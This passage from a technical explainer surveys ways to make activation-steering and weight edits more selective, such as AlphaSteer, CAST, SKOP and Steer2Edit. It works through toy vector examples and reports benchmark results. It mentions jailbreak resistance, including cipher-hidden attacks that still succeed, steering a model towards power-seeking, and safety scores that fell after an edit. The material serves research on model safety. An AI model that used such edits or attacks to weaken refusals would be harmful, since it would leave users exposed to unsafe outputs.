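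Tests of later computation need less prior knowledge. Suppose an edit is meant to make a model defer to its user. If the user changes their mind, a model that has become more deferential should adopt the new opinion. If it keeps giving the answer the user first favoured, the edit has probably just promoted that answer. Grant and colleagues also recommend varying the context and reporting how far each edit moves activations from their normal range. An edit no larger than the natural difference between two inputs is better evidence of where a behaviour is represented than one 77 times as large, though even a small edit can activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

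How much of this is necessary depends on the purpose. Wang and Veitch note that a successful edit always supports the weakest claim, that changing this place can change the behaviour. That may be enough for a developer who only wants less flattery, provided the side effects are acceptable. Monitoring a model for flattery by watching a few heads requires much more, because flattery must be impossible without those heads. In the two-dimensional example, a monitor that measured activations along v would distinguish the two inputs perfectly, but the difference it measured would give no information about the output, which is 0 for both.

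## Can edits be made more selective?

Since 2025, researchers have proposed many ways to reduce an edit's side effects while keeping its effect on the target behaviour. Some methods change the direction, while others apply the edit only to some prompts, move it to another part of the model or write it into the weights. Most of them beat ordinary steering in their developers' own tests, but those tests mainly measure general abilities such as maths, so they provide little evidence about side effects on other behaviours.

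### Removing overlap from the direction

In the toy example, adding 1.5v to h = (2, 1), where v = (0.6, 0.8), also raises a second feature, read along u = (1, 0), from 2 to 2.9. Removing the overlap between v and u protects the second feature:

v − (u·v)u = (0, 0.8)

Adding 1.5 times this vector gives (2, 2.2). The second feature stays at 2, but the component along v rises by 0.96 instead of 1.5. Getting the full increase requires adding (0, 1.875), which is 25% longer than 1.5v. In general, if the two directions have a cosine of c, removing the overlap leaves 1 − c² of the intended effect, and restoring the rest makes the edit 1/√(1 − c²) times as long as the original. With a cosine of 0.9, 19% of the effect remains, and the restored edit is 2.3 times as long. A longer edit is more likely to disturb other features that it wasn't designed to protect.

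Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, extend this to any number of directions. They put the directions in the columns of a matrix D and compute G = DᵀD, which contains the dot product of every pair. The edit is

h′ = h + DG⁻¹w

where w lists how far the activation should move along each direction. Since DᵀDG⁻¹w = w, it moves by exactly the requested amounts. To protect a behaviour, a developer includes its direction and requests a movement of zero. In the toy example, requesting 1.5 along v and 0 along u gives (0, 1.875) again.

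Pan and colleagues steered Llama 3.2 3B towards one of four values, such as factual accuracy or social justice, in its answers to 200 questions about climate. A second language model compared each answer with the unedited one and decided which put more emphasis on a given value. A result of 50% therefore means no change:

| How they computed the directions | Target value: plain, corrected | Other values: plain, corrected |
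|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 55.2%, 56.8% | 49.4%, 42.9% |
| PCA | 53.3%, 57.5% | 49.6%, 49.5% |
| Single pair of prompts | 52.1%, 53.4% | 48.2%, 46.9% |

Their score is the figure for the target value minus the figure for other values. For the difference in means, the correction raised this score from 5.9 to 14.0 points, mostly because the answers emphasised the other values less than the unedited model did. Before the correction, the edit had left those values almost unchanged on average. If a selective edit should leave other behaviours unchanged, the correction made this one less selective, although an answer that stresses one value may inevitably have less room for others. The PCA result is better evidence for the method, because the target rose and the other values did not change.

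Removing overlap between steering directions can cause a side effect. In the earlier example, the writing vectors were (1, 1) for sycophancy and (0, 1) for politeness. Removing their overlap changes the sycophancy edit to (1, 0), which lowers politeness. The edit should be perpendicular to politeness's reading vector instead of its writing vector. Reading and steering directions can be very different. For example, Pan and colleagues found cosines of only 0.01 to 0.09 between directions that detected a value and directions that steered towards it.

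Instructing the model to emphasise the value scored 16.9 points, not significantly different from the corrected edit's 14.0. Using both scored 27.7, so the edit had an effect beyond that of the instruction.

Other methods don't need a list of behaviours to protect. Concept DAS trains the direction to reproduce outputs that the model gives naturally. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) fixes the length of the edited activation x and its alignment with the steering direction, then chooses the x that minimises

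(x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h)

where Σ is the average of hhᵀ over ordinary text. This penalises movement along directions in which ordinary activations are large.

### Leaving ordinary prompts unchanged

AlphaSteer protects a set of prompts instead of a set of features. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, wanted a model to refuse more jailbreaks without refusing harmless requests. They replaced the fixed steering vector with one that depends on the activation:

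h′ = h + λΔh

The matrix Δ should turn activations from ordinary prompts into zero and activations from harmful prompts into the refusal direction r.

Suppose ordinary prompts produce activations such as (2, 0) and (3, 0), and a harmful prompt produces (2, 1). If the edit Δh is a vector r multiplied by the second coordinate of h, it is zero for the ordinary prompts and r for the harmful one. The vector r can point in any direction, so protecting the ordinary prompts doesn't weaken the intended effect. This works only if the activations for harmful prompts have some component that those for ordinary prompts lack.

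To build Δ, Sheng and colleagues first find the null space of the ordinary activations, the set of directions along which none of them has a component. If P projects onto this space, any matrix of the form Δ = MP leaves the ordinary activations unchanged. They then fit M by least squares, with a penalty on large matrices, so that MP maps each harmful activation close to r. Real activations vary at least slightly in almost every direction, so they treat the directions with the least variation as the null space. The protection is therefore approximate and may not extend to prompts unlike those in the sample.

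They compared AlphaSteer with adding r to every prompt and with conditional activation steering (CAST), which adds a refusal vector only when a detector classifies the prompt as harmful. In each cell, the first number is the share of jailbreak attacks that failed. The second is the average score on four tests of ordinary use, including two of maths:

| Model | No edit | r always added | CAST | AlphaSteer |
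|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48%, 67 | 100%, 29 | 81%, 30 | 92%, 67 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21%, 78 | 100%, 20 | 67%, 30 | 97%, 76 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25%, 64 | 99%, 2 | 73%, 25 | 98%, 62 |

AlphaSteer stopped nearly as many attacks as the constant edit, and scores for ordinary use fell by less than two points. It was weaker against one type of attack, which hides the request in a cipher. Only 63% of those attacks failed in Llama.

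The ranking of these methods depends on who runs the comparison. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) introduces DSAS and reports that it achieves better trade-offs than AlphaSteer in all three models tested. AlphaSteer did worst on Qwen 2.5 7B, where Sheng and colleagues had found a loss of only 1.7 points.

### Deciding when to edit

CAST and DSAS both multiply the steering vector by a gate g, which depends on the current activation:

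h′ = h + αg(h)v

In CAST, g is 1 if the activation is sufficiently aligned with a "condition" direction and 0 otherwise. In DSAS, g is the output of a probe and can be any value from 0 to 1.

An edit that relies on a detector is misapplied when the detector misclassifies a prompt. In tests by Sheng and colleagues, all three models scored zero on both maths benchmarks with CAST, which they attribute to the detector mistaking maths problems for malicious prompts. Yet Llama with CAST answered 90% of a set of safe questions designed to reveal excessive refusals, compared with 92% for the unedited model. A developer who checked only those questions would have missed the failure. An average over all prompts could also hide it if few of them were maths problems.

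The failure isn't inevitable, because models lost much less ability with CAST in other groups' tests, which used different detectors and target behaviours. But even a perfect gate only limits which prompts an edit affects, and doesn't make the edit more selective on those prompts. This matters for sycophancy, because a user who wants praise for a flawed plan also needs the model to reason correctly about the plan.

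Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, add a second gate that decides which coordinates of the activation to change:

h′ = h + αg(h)(m ⊙ v)

The list m contains a 1 for each coordinate to edit and a 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies two lists coordinate by coordinate. A coordinate has to pass two tests to get a 1:

- **Does it carry information about the behaviour?** Fereidouni and colleagues estimate how often the coordinate is higher on a random example of the unwanted behaviour than on a random example of the desired one. With 700 examples of each, it passes if the answer is below about 39% or above about 61%.
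- **Does it currently look like the unwanted behaviour?** They fit a normal distribution to the coordinate's values for each kind of example. It passes if its current value is more likely under the distribution for the unwanted behaviour. If the two averages are 1 and −1 and the spreads are equal, the edit applies only when the value is above 0.

The first test is fixed in advance, and the second can change at every token. Leaving out coordinates also changes the direction of the edit. If only the second coordinate passes, adding v = (0.6, 0.8) becomes adding (0, 0.8).

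Unedited Gemma 3 4B produced toxic continuations 6.52% of the time. With the same limit on lost ability for every method, DSAS reduced this to 3.52%, and DSAS with the new gates reduced it to 0.48%. Adding the gates to CAST lowered its rate from 3.70% to 2.14%. Most of the gain came from the second test. The gates helped less with removing a concept, such as "baby" or "football", from the text of Qwen3 1.7B. CAST with the gates cut mentions to 61% of the original rate, compared with 67% for CAST alone. Fereidouni and colleagues measured lost ability only by text prediction and one knowledge test, and both models are small.

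### Keeping attention on the right tokens

Instead of editing the residual stream, researchers can edit the queries that attention heads use to choose which earlier tokens to read. A head computes a query q from the current token and a key k from every token it can read. The score for token j is q·kⱼ/√d, where d is the number of dimensions, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Adding λr to the query changes the score by

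λ(r·kⱼ)/√d

If an edit changes every attention score by the same amount, the attention weights stay the same. Otherwise, attention shifts between tokens. Suppose a maths problem gives a price, and the head scores that token 2 and an irrelevant token 0, so their weights are 88% and 12%. If the edit lowers the first score to 0.5, the weights become 62% and 38%, and the head takes less information from the price token.

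Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, found this kind of error in Llama 3.1 8B. After they steered the model towards power-seeking, its response to one maths problem included "the cost of the pizza is not provided", although the price was in the problem.

Their method, SKOP, removes the part of r that moves attention away from important tokens. For each head, they run the model on ordinary tasks and find the smallest set of tokens that receives 80% of the attention. They compute the differences between the keys of these tokens and the keys of all the others, and collect the main directions of those differences in a matrix U. The corrected vector is

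r′ = (I − UUᵀ)r

where I is the identity matrix. They apply the correction only to the 20% of heads where r would move the most attention. The edit can still shift attention among the important tokens, which Luo and colleagues think explains why steering continues to work. When they adapted AlphaSteer's null-space constraint to suppress all changes in attention, removing directions that accounted for just 20% of the variation in the keys eliminated most of the steering effect.

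| Edit to Llama 3.1 8B | Power-seeking (1 to 4) | Truthfulness | Maths | Average of four ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.83 | 46.1 | 75.2 | 59.6 |
| Query steering | 2.55 | 66.1 | 22.5 | 26.6 |
| SKOP | 2.51 | 65.9 | 66.6 | 55.5 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 2.49 | 76.8 | 14.0 | 20.3 |
| CAST | 2.04 | 58.2 | 41.8 | 38.9 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 2.31 | 55.4 | 29.0 | 34.2 |

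Luo and colleagues report that SKOP keeps over 95% of the effect of query steering and loses less than 10% of the model's general ability. The average loss was about 7%, but maths accuracy fell by 8.6 points, or 11%. They chose the strength of each edit to maximise the target behaviour, regardless of the effect on other abilities, which makes the methods without a safeguard look especially harmful. But SKOP preserved ability much better than plain query steering across the range of strengths they tried.

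SKOP's advantage over query steering persisted in long prompts. When the model had to retrieve a fact from 16,000 tokens of text, its accuracy was 98% without an edit, 73% with query steering and 88% with SKOP. The correction doesn't carry over directly to the residual stream, where an edit changes queries, keys and everything else that later layers compute.

### Rotating instead of adding

Adding a vector usually changes an activation's length as well as its direction. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, avoid this by rotating the activation within a plane:

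h′ = h − BBᵀh + BRBᵀh

The columns of B are two perpendicular directions, the first of which is a difference in means, and R is a two-dimensional rotation. The formula rotates the part of h that lies in the plane of these two directions and leaves the rest of h unchanged. Dang and Ngo apply it only at layers where the average activations for the two sets of examples have opposite signs along the steering direction.

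Tests of the method covered refusal in eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Perplexity stayed below the chosen limit at every rotation angle, whereas an earlier rotation method often pushed it over the limit in the smallest models. Average scores for general ability barely changed, but each ability test had only 100 questions, too few to detect a loss of a few points.

An edit can preserve an activation's length and still change features other than its target. Rotating the toy activation (2, 1) until it points along v gives (1.34, 1.79). The component along v rises only from 2 to 2.24, because it can't exceed the activation's length. The second feature falls from 2 to 1.34, and the third, along (−0.8, 0.6), goes from −1 to 0, although adding v would have left it unchanged. In a real model, a rotation can change any feature whose direction lies partly in the plane of rotation, but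 it doesn't change features perpendicular to that plane.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested whether the length of activations matters. They rescaled every activation to length 1 in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity still worked almost as well. Probes that used only the length did little better than chance. Information about these concepts therefore lies mainly in the angle. But when they rotated activations strongly towards a concept, also making them up to 20% longer reduced perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8 compared with keeping the length constant, and barely changed the effect on the concept.

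Rotation may also suit some behaviours better than others. When Chen and colleagues applied the earlier rotation method to sycophancy, their results improved by only 2.2 percentage points on average. That method moves every activation to the same angle within the plane, whatever the prompt. They argue that this is enough for refusal, which is close to a yes-or-no decision, but too crude for sycophancy, where responses can fall anywhere between flattery and honesty.

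### From activation edits to weight edits

A developer can also build an edit into the weights, so that the model needs no special code when it runs. This is possible because the residual stream is the sum of a token's original vector, called its embedding, and the outputs of the blocks. In the equations that Zhang and colleagues set out, each output has the form Wa, where a is a vector computed inside the block and W is the last matrix it passes through. To keep the direction v out of the stream, we replace every such W with (I − vvᵀ)W. The component of the new output along v is

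vᵀ(I − vvᵀ)Wa = vᵀWa − (vᵀv)vᵀWa = 0

because vᵀv = 1. If everything added to the stream has no component along v, neither does their sum, at any layer or token.

The result holds only if the edit covers everything that writes to the stream, including the embeddings, any position vectors added to them, and the constant terms (biases) in each block's output. It also requires that nothing reintroduce v between W and the stream. Gemma models can do this because they normalise a block's output and rescale its coordinates before adding it to the stream. For example, the vector (0.8, −0.6) has no component along v = (0.6, 0.8), but doubling its first coordinate gives (1.6, −0.6), which has a component of 0.48 along v.

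Under these conditions, the edited model behaves exactly like the original with v projected out after every addition to the stream, so it has the same side effects. Ordinary steering can also be built into the weights, because adding αv to a block's bias adds αv to the stream at every token. Once an edit is in the weights, though, a developer can no longer turn it on and off for different prompts.

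### Spreading the edit over components

Weight edits can be more selective if their strength varies across the model. In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) use a steering vector to decide how much to change each attention head and each neuron in the feed-forward blocks. For a component with output matrix W, the change is

ΔW = λvkᵀ, where k = Wᵀv/|Wᵀv|

This is a rank-one edit, so it can move the output only along v, whatever the input. Substituting k gives ΔW = (λ/|Wᵀv|)vvᵀW, which is a scaled version of the projection above. Setting λ = −|Wᵀv| removes v completely, and a positive λ strengthens it.

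To choose λ, Sun and colleagues compute the cosine c between v and the component's output for an average input. They then set

λ = sign(c) × max(|c| − t, 0)/s

where t is a threshold and s controls the overall size of the edits. With t = 0.2 and s = 0.5, components with cosines of 0.6, 0.1 and −0.4 get strengths of 0.8, 0 and −0.4. Components that already promote the behaviour do so more strongly, those that oppose it do so less, and those with little connection to it stay the same.

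Sun and colleagues tested the method on resisting jailbreaks, preferring true answers and shortening chains of reasoning, using two models for each behaviour. They compared it with three kinds of activation steering, matching average scores on tests such as maths and programming. It beat the best of the three by 17.2% on safety and 9.8% on truthfulness, and cut the length of reasoning by 12.2% more. Contrastive activation addition came close on safety in one of the two models. The edits for safety and truthfulness mostly changed a few attention heads, while those for shorter reasoning mostly changed feed-forward neurons in many layers.

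### Choosing the least disruptive correction

Removing a component along v doesn't require moving the activation along v. Any change b with the right dot product will do. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, use this freedom to reduce side effects. Their report describes how the company Thomson Reuters adapted open models, among them Qwen3.5-397B, which has 397 billion parameters. They write the edit as

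ΔW = b(vᵀW), with v·b = −λ

where λ is the fraction of the component to remove. Ordinary projection uses b = −λv. Chen and colleagues instead choose the b that minimises Σ Fᵢbᵢ², where Fᵢ is the Fisher information, or estimated sensitivity, for coordinate i. The solution is

b = −λg/(v·g), with gᵢ = vᵢ/Fᵢ

In practice they add 5% of the average F to every Fᵢ, so that coordinates with almost no measured sensitivity don't receive enormous changes.

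For example, suppose the toy model is four times as sensitive to the first coordinate as to the second, so F = (4, 1). With λ = 1 and v = (0.6, 0.8), the formula gives b = (−0.21, −1.10). Both this edit and ordinary projection remove the whole component along v from the output (2, 1):

| Edit | Result | Component along v | Second feature, along (1, 0) | Σ Fᵢbᵢ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary projection | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0.8 | 2.08 |
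| Fisher-weighted | (1.59, −1.19) | 0 | 1.59 | 1.37 |

The weighted edit makes a larger change overall but puts most of it where the model is less sensitive. The second feature benefits here only because it lies along the sensitive coordinate. If F is the same for every coordinate, the two edits are identical.

Chen and colleagues used the method to change how models answer politically contested questions. They searched over 201 combinations of direction, location and strength for the weighted edits, and did the same for ordinary projection. At any given rate of unwanted answers, the weighted edits had a 51–80% lower KL divergence from the original model than ordinary projection did, measured on a broad set of other prompts. This doesn't isolate the benefit of the weighting, because the search for weighted edits minimised the same KL measure used in the comparison, while the search for projections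 minimised a narrower one, based on a single token and fewer prompts.

They then trained the edited models further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Both the 397-billion-parameter model and a 35-billion-parameter one gained about 75 points on a 100-point scale measuring the intended change. The average score on 18 ability tests stayed within a point of the original, and the rate of refusing unsafe requests fell by 0.8 points.

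Those results came from models answering without a separate reasoning stage. The report's main comparison, with reasoning turned on, shows much larger side effects in the bigger model. Its political neutrality score rose from 51.5% to 85.3%, but its score on adversarial safety tests fell from 95.9% to 78.8%, and a separate robustness score fell from 66.7% to 42.2%. In the smaller model, the corresponding safety scores fell by less than two points. Chen and colleagues don't report these tests for the edit alone, so it is unclear whether the edit or the later training caused the drops.
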